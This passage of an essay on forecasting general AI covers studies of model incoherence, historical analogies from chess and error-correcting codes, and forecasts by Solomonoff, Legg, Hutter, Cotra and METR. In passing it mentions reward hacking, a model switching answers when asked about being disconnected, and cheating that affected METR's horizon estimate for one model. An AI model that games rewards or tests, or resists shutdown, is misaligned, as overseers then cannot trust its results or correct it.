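| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming problems from SWE-bench Verified and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Long reasoning often indicates a hard question, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

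Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, but this second trend was noisy, and Llama 3 models did not show it on one of the two benchmarks. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. As the networks grew from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

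The two studies measure different things, so both results can be true of the same model. Mazeika and colleagues test whether a model's short answers to different questions, which have no right answers, fit together. Hägele and colleagues test whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, and how far that answer is from a known target. A chess player who always wants to win but blunders unpredictably would look consistent in the first study and incoherent in the second. The utilities fitted in the first study also allow for random variation in the answers, which is what the second study measures.

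Low incoherence also doesn't show that a model has a goal. A model that fails a programming task every time has no variance, so Hägele and colleagues would count its error as pure bias, but it may just be unable to do the task. As the table shows, a model whose success rate on such a task rises from 10% to 50% becomes more incoherent by this measure. Accuracy hardly changed between short and long attempts, so that comparison is more convincing than the one between small and large models.

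The two studies come closest on the safety questions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest, so it is not typical. But it shows that a model can reason its way to opposite preferences from the same starting point. A direct test would measure one model's preferences through quick answers, then check whether they persist through an hour of work on a task where they matter. Both studies used only models released by mid-2025, and we don't yet know how later models would do.

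Which result matters more also depends on how the model is trained. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose stated goal they thought was the right one. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, as in reward hacking, most errors of very capable models could come from consistently pursuing it.

Developers have not needed models with a single utility function, though they do want reliable ones. One proven way to reduce variance is to average several attempts. On the science questions, this reduced o4-mini's variance in proportion to the number of attempts, so 32 attempts left about 3% of it. Averaging can work for an agent that answers questions, but not when the first attempt does something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

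## How long did earlier ideal solutions take to become working machines?

A theory that makes unrealistic assumptions can still eventually lead to working machines. Once an ideal solution existed on paper, engineers took 47 years to build anything close to it in chess and 45 years in communication over noisy channels. If AIXI, proposed in 2000, followed the same pattern, it would lead to general AI in about 2046.

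### Chess

In principle, anyone can solve chess by listing every possible continuation to the end of the game and working backwards. The rules give the result of each final position. One move earlier, the player whose turn it is picks the best result available, and so on back to the first move. Ernst Zermelo argued in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon published a plan for a practical chess program and explained why it could not follow this procedure. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. Working through them at Deep Blue's speed of 200 million a second would take over 10¹⁰⁴ years.

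Shannon proposed stopping the search after a few moves and estimating how good each resulting position was. His sample formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and for the number of available moves. He doubted that a program should search every line to the same depth, since three moves by each side produce about a billion positions. Evaluating a million positions a second, a program would need over 16 minutes per move. He expected a program that looked only at promising lines to play better.

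Better search methods closed part of the gap. In the 1950s, researchers found that once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. This method, alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full search. With 30 moves per position and three moves by each side, it reduces the number of final positions the program must examine from 729 million to about 54,000 in the best case.

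Hardware contributed even more. A program that Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote for an IBM computer in 1957 examined about five positions a second. Deep Blue was around 40 million times as fast, partly because it had 480 chips designed only for chess. It also needed a great deal of human knowledge, including about 8,000 features for evaluating positions and openings that grandmasters helped prepare. When it beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, its search was closer to the uniform kind that Shannon had doubted than to the selective kind he preferred.

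A chess program that evaluates positions better can manage with much less speed. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, examined about 60,000 positions a second and defeated Stockfish, a leading program that examined about 60 million. Deep Blue needed its speed because it relied on the methods of 1997, and better methods later achieved more with far less search.

The 47 years are the time it took to beat the best human player, but nobody has solved chess yet. Complete databases of perfect play cover only positions with up to seven pieces, and the game starts with 32.

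### Communication over noisy channels

In 1948, Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity. Below this rate, a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes, and above it no code can. For a channel with bandwidth *B*, signal power *S* and random noise of power *N*, the capacity in bits per second is

$$
C=B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)
$$

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 29,900 bits per second.

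Shannon's proof did not provide a usable code. He showed that the average error rate of codes with randomly chosen words becomes tiny as the words get longer, so at least some of these codes must be good. But the obvious way to decode such a code is to compare the received signal with every possible code word. If a block of 1,000 bits carries a 500-bit message, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) words to check. This is the same kind of obstacle as AIXI's sum over programs.

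Engineers could measure how far they were from the limit by how much energy they needed to send each bit of a message reliably. The figures below are approximate, for an error rate of one in 100,000 bits or better. They use the theoretical minimum for a signal with two levels and one check bit per message bit as the unit:

| Method | Period | Energy per bit (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No error correction | | 8.7 |
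| Code of the type used on the Voyager space probes | 1970s | 2.5 |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 1.12 |
| Improved Gallager code | 2001 | 1.01 |

Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes in 1993. The sender encodes the same message twice with a simple code, the second time with the bits shuffled. The receiver has a decoder for each version. The first decoder estimates the probability that each bit is a 1 and passes the information it gained to the second, which uses it to improve its own estimates. The two decoders keep alternating in this way. In the 1993 test, the message blocks had 65,536 bits and each decoder ran 18 times. That takes tens of millions of simple steps, whereas an exhaustive comparison would involve 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ messages.

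Berrou, who worked on electronic circuits, came to the idea of turbo codes by thinking about feedback in amplifiers, not from Shannon's proof. Many coding theorists at first doubted the results. In the late 1990s, theorists recognised the decoder as a case of belief propagation, a method that Judea Pearl had developed in the 1980s for reasoning with probabilities in AI.

Robert Gallager had already come close in 1960. In his doctoral thesis at MIT, he described codes in which each check covers only a few bits, and decoded them by passing probabilities back and forth between bits and checks. The decoding was too demanding for the computers of the time, and most researchers neglected the codes for over 30 years. In the mid-1990s, David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered them and showed that they also performed close to Shannon's limit. So one of the main ideas was available 12 years after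 Shannon's theorem, but slow hardware and neglect delayed its use for much of the remaining time.

### What MIRI used chess to show

The chess case also appears in an argument about AI safety. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers also developed the reflective oracle. The paper starts with Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that a true machine could not play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess the position does not determine either player's next move.

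Shannon's description of chess as a search through a tree of moves removes this difficulty, because the machine can consider every possible reply without knowing which one the opponent will choose. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the full tree is too large to search, but they argue that it explains what a practical program is meant to approximate, and that without this explanation it would be hard to justify trusting a rule of thumb for chess. They wanted to give general intelligence a similar foundation.

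Their argument is about confidence, and they don't use it to predict a date. They say that a better understanding would help people design safe systems whether capable machines arrive in ten years or a hundred. They accept that applications have often come before theory, but argue that theory should come first when a mistake could kill people.

The history of chess supports this only in part. In 1912, Leonardo Torres Quevedo demonstrated a machine that could checkmate a lone king with a king and rook by following fixed rules, so one can build a limited chess machine without a general theory of search. Deep Blue's designers used Shannon's framework, but they had no proof that the machine's evaluations were good, and they learned how well it played mainly from test games. If a wrong evaluation loses a game, the designers can correct it afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein were concerned with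 systems whose errors might be found too late to correct.

### Two successes make a poor base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how long similar things took in the past. A base rate drawn from chess and coding can mislead, because people remember these cases for having ended in success. Suppose mathematicians publish ten ideal solutions in the same year, two lead to working machines after about 46 years, and the other eight still have not after 75. The average time for the two successes is about 46 years, but the median for all ten is over 75.

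Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare AIXI to an idealised chess computer and mention other fields where theory came first. Alan Turing described the abilities and limits of computers only several years before engineers built them. Richard Feynman pointed out in 1959 that the laws of physics would allow someone to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. Forty-eight years later, in 2007, researchers in Israel printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Researchers had been designing algorithms for quantum computers since the 1980s, but in 2014 Muehlhauser and Hibbard still described the machines as something "we cannot yet build". They add that AIXI-like models might never lead to useful designs.

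The choice of starting date can change the result by decades. Chess took 47 years counting from Shannon's paper to 1997, but 84 counting from 1913, when Zermelo already understood the logic of the full game tree. For general AI, the same 47 years would have ended in 2011 starting from Solomonoff's universal prior in 1964, or would end in 2047 starting from AIXI in 2000. Soares and Fallenstein thought that AIXI captures a large part of the problem but leaves out agents inside the world, so by their standard the foundation was still missing in 2014 and the count had not begun.

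The end point is just as flexible. In chess it was beating one person, and in coding it was getting within a small distance of a mathematical limit. If the end point in coding had been inventing a method capable of approaching that limit, Gallager would have reached it after 12 years. Anyone forecasting general AI has to specify whether they mean matching a typical person, matching the best experts or approaching AIXI, and approaching AIXI has no measurable end point.

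Both problems were also unusually well defined. A short program can recognise checkmate, and the rules of chess have hardly changed for centuries. An engineer can test a code by sending millions of simulated bits and counting the errors. Anyone with a new idea could therefore find out quickly whether it helped. Developers of general AI also have to decide what to reward and learn how the world works, so even a perfect substitute for AIXI's search would leave them with both tasks. On the other hand, they can spend far more than chess programmers could, and AI systems can now do part of the research. Two historical cases cannot show which of these opposing differences is larger.

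Deep Blue's design came from the ideal, since it ran a shortened version of the full search. Turbo codes came from circuit engineering, and Shannon's limit was a benchmark for their performance. Large language models are more like turbo codes, since engineers developed them first and theorists later explained them as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. If general AI arrives in this way, its date will depend on when such engineering succeeds and very little on how many years have passed since AIXI.

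Even people who understand both the ideal solution and the practical plan can misjudge how long a working machine will take. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write an early chess program, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

### Solomonoff's timetable

Three of the researchers behind universal AI have also given dates for general AI or discussed when it might come. The earliest was Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, who divided the remaining work into milestones:

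| Milestone | His estimate |
|---|---|
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself | with D, perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | with C, perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E: problem solving near human level in several fields | a few years after C and D |
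| F: capacity near that of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E |
| G: many times that capacity | about 11 years after F |

If "a few years" means three, his likelier range puts milestone E between 1995 and 2023, and his full range extends to 2048. He considered the general theory the most critical bottleneck because too few people were working on it.

Solomonoff guessed that computing power equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that the price would halve every four years. At that rate, it would fall about a thousandfold in 40 years, to about $10,000 in 2025. In an afterthought to the paper, he wrote that his 1985 figure might be 3 to 10 times too low.

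The price of computing has fallen much faster than Solomonoff assumed. The Cray-2, a supercomputer launched in 1985, cost over $10 million and could do at most about 1.9 billion operations a second. In 2023, a processor that cost about $30,000 could do about 34 trillion a second at similar precision. Computation per dollar therefore grew several million times, compared with about 700 times at the rate he assumed. He also imagined spending $10 million a year on the machines of milestone F, while Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

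Computing power has therefore been far more plentiful than Solomonoff expected, but no AI system has the capacity of the whole computer science community. Either his estimated price for brain-equivalent hardware was much too low, or the missing ideas took longer than the hardware, or probably both. Ten million dollars bought roughly one Cray-2, which could do fewer operations per second than a modern phone. He may have had cheaper, specialised parallel machines in mind, but they would have had to be thousands of times cheaper to change the conclusion.

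The milestones have also come in a different order. AIXI falls short of milestone B, the general theory, because Solomonoff required such a theory to include ways of implementing it on computers, which AIXI lacks. Language models can read almost any English text and use it to solve problems, and Zhang and colleagues' agent improved its own code, so versions of C and D exist without B. Solomonoff had allowed that something superficially like milestone E might be possible without a general theory, though his example was a large collection of hand-built expert systems. He was right that machines would have to learn language, because programming every nuance by hand would be too laborious. Lenat's underestimate of the work on Cyc supports this.

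Solomonoff also modelled what would happen after milestone F. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, including machines, with its human size equal to 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on AI researchers:

$$
\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx,\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt}=Ac
$$

In the first equation, spending adds machine researchers, and adds them faster when computing is cheap. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. He set *A* to 0.173, so that *x* doubles every four years with a community of size 1. Because each process speeds up the other, *c* becomes infinite after a finite time. That time is about 11 years if each year's budget could buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price, and 4.6 years with ten times that budget.

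Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but still thought that growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within those 11 years. This part of the forecast remains untested because it starts at milestone F. It depends on the assumption that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, which leaves out the time needed to build factories and run experiments.

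### Legg's 2028

Shane Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 is known mainly for how little it has changed. TIME reported in 2023 that he first made it more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He didn't begin his doctorate under Hutter until 2003, so the forecast cannot be a result of his work on universal AI.

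Legg's public reasoning relied heavily on hardware. His December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* begins its discussion with a graph of the fastest computers of the previous 50 years. The blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) that Legg expected machines capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, and gave a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036 for human-level AI. In 2022, Frontier became the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ on the standard supercomputer test, and by the end of 2024 only three machines on the public ranking had done so. AI processors reach such speeds more easily because they use less precise arithmetic. Legg's hardware trend was roughly right for the largest machines, but machines that fast did not become commonplace.

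At the end of 2011, Legg predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all of it learned, that could also solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them all. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could hold a conversation, describe images, play Atari games and control a robot arm, though it did not process sound. Legg's prediction was a few years early, but it described the direction of research well at a time when such systems seemed remote.

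The centre of Legg's forecast stayed at 2028, but the range widened. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050, whereas two years earlier the late end of his range was 2036. His target has also become more specific. The Decoder reports, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, that he now distinguishes minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Whether his forecast has slipped depends on which of these he originally meant by "human level".

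Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he saw no remaining "big blockers". He expected further research to deal with problems such as factual errors, weak understanding of video, and limits in models' memory and learning. *From AGI to ASI*, which he co-wrote in 2026, still lists continual learning as a weakness. Progress on the other problems fits his view, but it is too early to judge his forecast, and a 50% chance by 2028 could be a reasonable estimate even if the event doesn't happen by then.

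### Hutter's reluctance to give a date

In 2012, Hutter described the future rate of progress as virtually impossible to predict, but he was confident that universal AI would keep advancing and would speed up the rest of the field. He also wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error alone, and that this seemed feasible for a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW.

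Much of this happened, but with a different method. In 2020, five years after DQN, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above a standard human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Both systems used neural networks trained separately for each game. Hutter had picked a good test but overestimated what his own approach would achieve.

According to an unsigned episode summary in the Art Bell Archive (2015), Hutter later told the radio host Art Bell that human-level AI was 20 to 30 years away, which means between 2035 and 2045. The summary gives no calculation behind the figure. Hutter was also unsure whether versatile robots or superintelligent algorithms would come first, according to the summary.

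On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Marcus Hutter said that a definition of intelligence that accounted for limited computation would be even more useful than AIXI, but that nobody had found one that was even halfway satisfactory. He doubted that general AI needed a physical robot, and thought the most promising approach was to train an agent in a virtual environment, possibly a simulated three-dimensional world. Virtual environments have since become an important part of training, but most developers start with a network that has already learned from text. GPT-3, which showed how much such a network could learn from text alone, appeared a few months after the interview.

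## How do forecasters get from the gap to a date?

The AIXI equation includes nothing that changes from year to year, so it can't be used on its own to predict a date. Forecasters have to add assumptions about what a working machine needs beyond the equation and how quickly people are developing it. Depending on those assumptions, forecasts for general AI can range from next year to several centuries away.

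### One missing insight

Some people expect general AI to come suddenly because they think intelligence has a short description. AIXI's definition fits on one line, and human DNA would fit on a memory stick. If the essential idea is that short, one person could think of it, and a computer that used it might soon be far more capable than any before it. The date would then depend on when somebody has the idea, which nobody can predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argued that a sudden jump was possible in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, though he relied at least as much on the idea that an AI could improve itself.

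However, a short description can be hard to find. A modern encryption key may be only 256 bits long, yet no computer can guess it. A short description can also require too much computation to run, as AIXI does. Brian Tomasik argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) that even a theoretically optimal algorithm needs a lot of hardware, approximations, or most likely both, which makes a slower path more likely. Legg's proof that no simple program can be a nearly universal predictor is another reason to doubt that one short idea would be enough.

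The transformer is probably the closest recent example of such an insight. Its designers published it in 2017, and a basic version takes only a few hundred lines of code. But GPT-3 came three years later and dependable coding agents about eight, after developers had enormously increased the data and computation used for training.

Gradual progress can look sudden to the people who use the result. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such tasks, and one that does so 99.9% of the time completes 90%. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin gives this kind of explanation for why tens of thousands of programmers began handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025. In his view, the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough that delegating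 a well-specified task became faster than doing it oneself. Such a jump is therefore weak evidence that someone has found a missing insight.

### Many small improvements

Hanson drew the opposite conclusion from his nine years as an AI researcher. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, he says he never saw the choice among reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and that getting many details right matters more in most big systems. To become much better at learning, a project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. If people have to work out those details one after another, general AI will come slowly, and no small team will get far ahead of the rest.

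Tomasik found this persuasive. He put the chance that humans would produce at least human-level AI within about 300 years at perhaps 75%, barring a major disaster such as nuclear war and setting aside anthropic considerations, which concern what people can infer from the fact that they exist. If the chance were the same every year, it would be just under 0.5%, and the median date would be 150 years away. But Tomasik can hardly have meant to spread the probability so evenly, because he says in the same essay that AI will transform the world later this century.

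The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people have to supply the details one by one. A single pretraining run can improve a model at translation, chemistry and programming at once. So even if the details are as numerous as Hanson thought, models may acquire them quickly. Tomasik himself observed that machine-learning algorithms matter less than the data they learn from. He inferred that hardware limits many of the gains, and expected hardware to grow steadily.

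### Enough computation

If training finds the details by itself, a forecaster may not need a theory of intelligence. They would only need to estimate how much computation it takes to train a general AI and when somebody will be able to afford it.

In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the best-known estimate of this kind, Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would have an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. She estimated the computation required from several comparisons with biology. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years (about a billion seconds). All the brains in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. Other estimates fell in between and depended partly on how long an AI would have to act before it learned whether it had succeeded. Cotra combined these estimates with projections of prices, spending and algorithms,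 and arrived at a median date of around 2050. Two years later she moved it to around 2040.

Cotra's highest estimate of the computation needed to train a general AI is 10^17 times her lowest. Genewein and colleagues assume that effective computation grows by a factor of 10 each year, a rounded product of growth in hardware, spending and algorithms (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). At that rate, the two estimates are 17 years apart. Cotra gave both little weight, and the lower one, the computation a brain performs in 32 years, has already proved too low if taken literally. The largest training runs now use about 500 times that amount and have not produced a general AI.

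The growth rate is uncertain too. If general AI needs a million times as much effective computation as today's largest runs, getting there would take six years at tenfold growth a year. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would shorten this to about four and a half years. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing at the original rates, it would take more than nine years.

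The supply of computing power shows some signs of strain. Wiblin reports that the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year over the last decade, but the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has risen by 50% since December 2025. He also expects the AI industry to be buying a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030. After that, it could no longer grow by taking production away from phones and games.

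Forecasters also face the harder question of what the extra computation will achieve. Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth in computation brings only linear progress if each further step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, but exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to computation. They say nobody can give a definitive answer. A compute-based forecast therefore needs an estimate of how much computation is enough, and neither the growth rates nor the theory of universal AI provides one.

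### An ability that training does not supply

More computation will not help if current methods leave something out, and people who argue that they do usually point to learning on the job. A new employee makes mistakes, remembers what went wrong and is much more useful after six months. A language model normally starts each new task with the same abilities, plus whatever notes the surrounding software has kept. If scaling can't fix this, general AI has to wait for a new idea, and forecasters can't predict when that idea will come from the growth of computation alone.

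Several prominent researchers have made versions of this argument. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that Yann LeCun, who helped develop the convolutional network, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Richard Sutton told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that language models imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. This criticism is consistent with his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, because he recommended methods that learn from experience and does not think that pretraining on human text is one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work.

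The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, added an argument based on laboratories' spending on training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. He wrote in December 2025 that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job, and that general AI is not close if they aren't.

Patel overlooks an economic reason to teach skills in advance. A company has to train each employee separately, whereas one training run can teach every copy of a model. If a high-quality copy of Slack costs $300,000 as a training environment, that is 30 cents per user for a model with a million users. Buying environments can therefore make sense even if the model could also learn from each user. However, this works only for skills that many customers share, not for the habits of one particular office.

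*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues more broadly that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need for that practice. Learning more from each example does not help if the data do not exist. Simulations don't help either, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand. If this is right, the date depends on how quickly companies put AI to work in ordinary jobs, where the missing experience is, and the gap can shrink without any new idea.

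Recent events count against the more confident versions. Two months after his October remark, Karpathy compared the new coding agents to a powerful "alien tool" and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. As far as Wiblin could tell, developers had made no progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning and world models, and had instead used more data, computation and reinforcement learning. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 also showed that models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. This doesn't show that every ability will come from scaling, and Wiblin still lists original insight and learning quickly in situations very different from the training data as things current models may lack. But critics have repeatedly called an ability essential shortly before systems managed without it, so a forecaster should want a test that shows when the ability is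 missing.

### Measuring tidy tasks and correcting for the rest

Many forecasters now avoid choosing between these arguments. They start from a measured trend in how AI systems perform on tests, then adjust for the difference between the tests and real work.

The trend they use most often is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, from recognising which of four files is a script, which takes three seconds, to projects of up to 30 hours. METR paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful ones took. It then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve:

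$$
p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}
$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A system's 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On such a curve, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours completes 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and about 12% of 167-hour tasks, the length METR uses for a month of work.

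The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the AI spends on them. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the AI's chance of success on a particular task may be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeating an attempt helps only with some tasks.

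The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, with faster growth since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and put the doubling time from 2024 at 89 days, but in March it corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent values. Later estimates, including the one Wiblin uses, are close to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

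Nearly all the tasks involve software, and a program can score all of them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues checked each of the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the environment changes on its own and whether the task uses up a limited resource. The average task had 3.2 kinds, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

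Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate to about eight percentage points below what the task's length would predict. But performance on messier tasks improved just as fast. On tasks of less than an hour, the success rate rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half. This is the main evidence that forecasters can treat messiness as a fixed handicap, but it is limited because even the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could score.

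These figures also allow a rough estimate of the handicap. Near a success rate of 50%, one more point of messiness lowers the success rate about as much as making the task 50% longer. A research paper with nine points is nearly six above the average test task, so it would be about as hard as a tidy task nine times as long. With 15 points, it would be about as hard as a tidy task 85 times as long. Both estimates assume that the effect stays the same well beyond the range that Kwa and colleagues tested. They may also be too high, since the researchers picked the 16 properties partly because they expected them to be hard for the models of the time.

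The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will exist. It defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A forecast published in 2025 with the group's scenario *AI 2027* started from the date when AI would reach the top of a research engineering benchmark, then added time for each remaining difference between the benchmark and the job. The AI would have to handle longer tasks and larger bodies of code, work without ready-made feedback, keep several related projects going, learn skills specific to the company, and be cheap and fast enough. The forecast also added time for gaps that nobody had thought of. Readers can use such a list to find which assumption they disagree with, but most of the individual delays are the forecasters'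 guesses.

### From 16 hours to a month

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). At four months per doubling, that takes about 14 months, which gives a date in the middle of 2027.

Now suppose that real tasks are ten times harder than test tasks, in the sense that an AI with a 160-hour horizon on the test can only do 16-hour tasks at work. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which adds about 13 months and moves the date to the late summer of 2028. The doubling time matters more:

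| Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | Delay if real tasks are ten times harder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 23 months | 47 months |

Kwa and colleagues make the same point with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. On the older trend, they expected a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. Even a tenfold measurement error would therefore move the date much less than such a change in the trend.

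A missing ability, by contrast, can limit the horizon for as long as it is missing. Suppose each hour of a project brings a 1% chance of needing something the AI cannot do at all. This would block 15% of 16-hour projects and 81% of month-long ones. However much the AI improved in other respects, its 50% horizon could never exceed 69 hours, so the calculation would give no date for a month-long horizon. The tests so far would hardly have revealed the problem, since it blocks few 16-hour projects.

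Forecasters also have a reason to expect faster growth. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI that could do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate, because no task would be too long for it. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

The example's 16-hour starting point is doubtful. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because it has too few long ones. Its later result for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. The 16 hours is also the time a task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio is typical, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take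 an experienced employee about one to three.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere the line is nearly straight. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are factors of ten. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend so far. But the worked example assumes that the line stays straight up to a month, and METR has almost no tasks that could test this.

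### How large is the correction?

If AI's gains on test tasks carried over fully to real work, programmers who use it should finish far more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three:

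| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes ready for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but finished releases rose by only 30%. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and agents working alongside the developer raised them by about 20%. Together these account for almost all of the 30% increase, so agents that work on their own seem to have added very little to releases so far.

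Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. At that elasticity, in a single stage of production where the two count equally and human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 24%, and an infinite amount would raise it by only 26%. Making AI better at writing code would then add almost nothing more, but an AI that could also do the reviewing would remove the limit.

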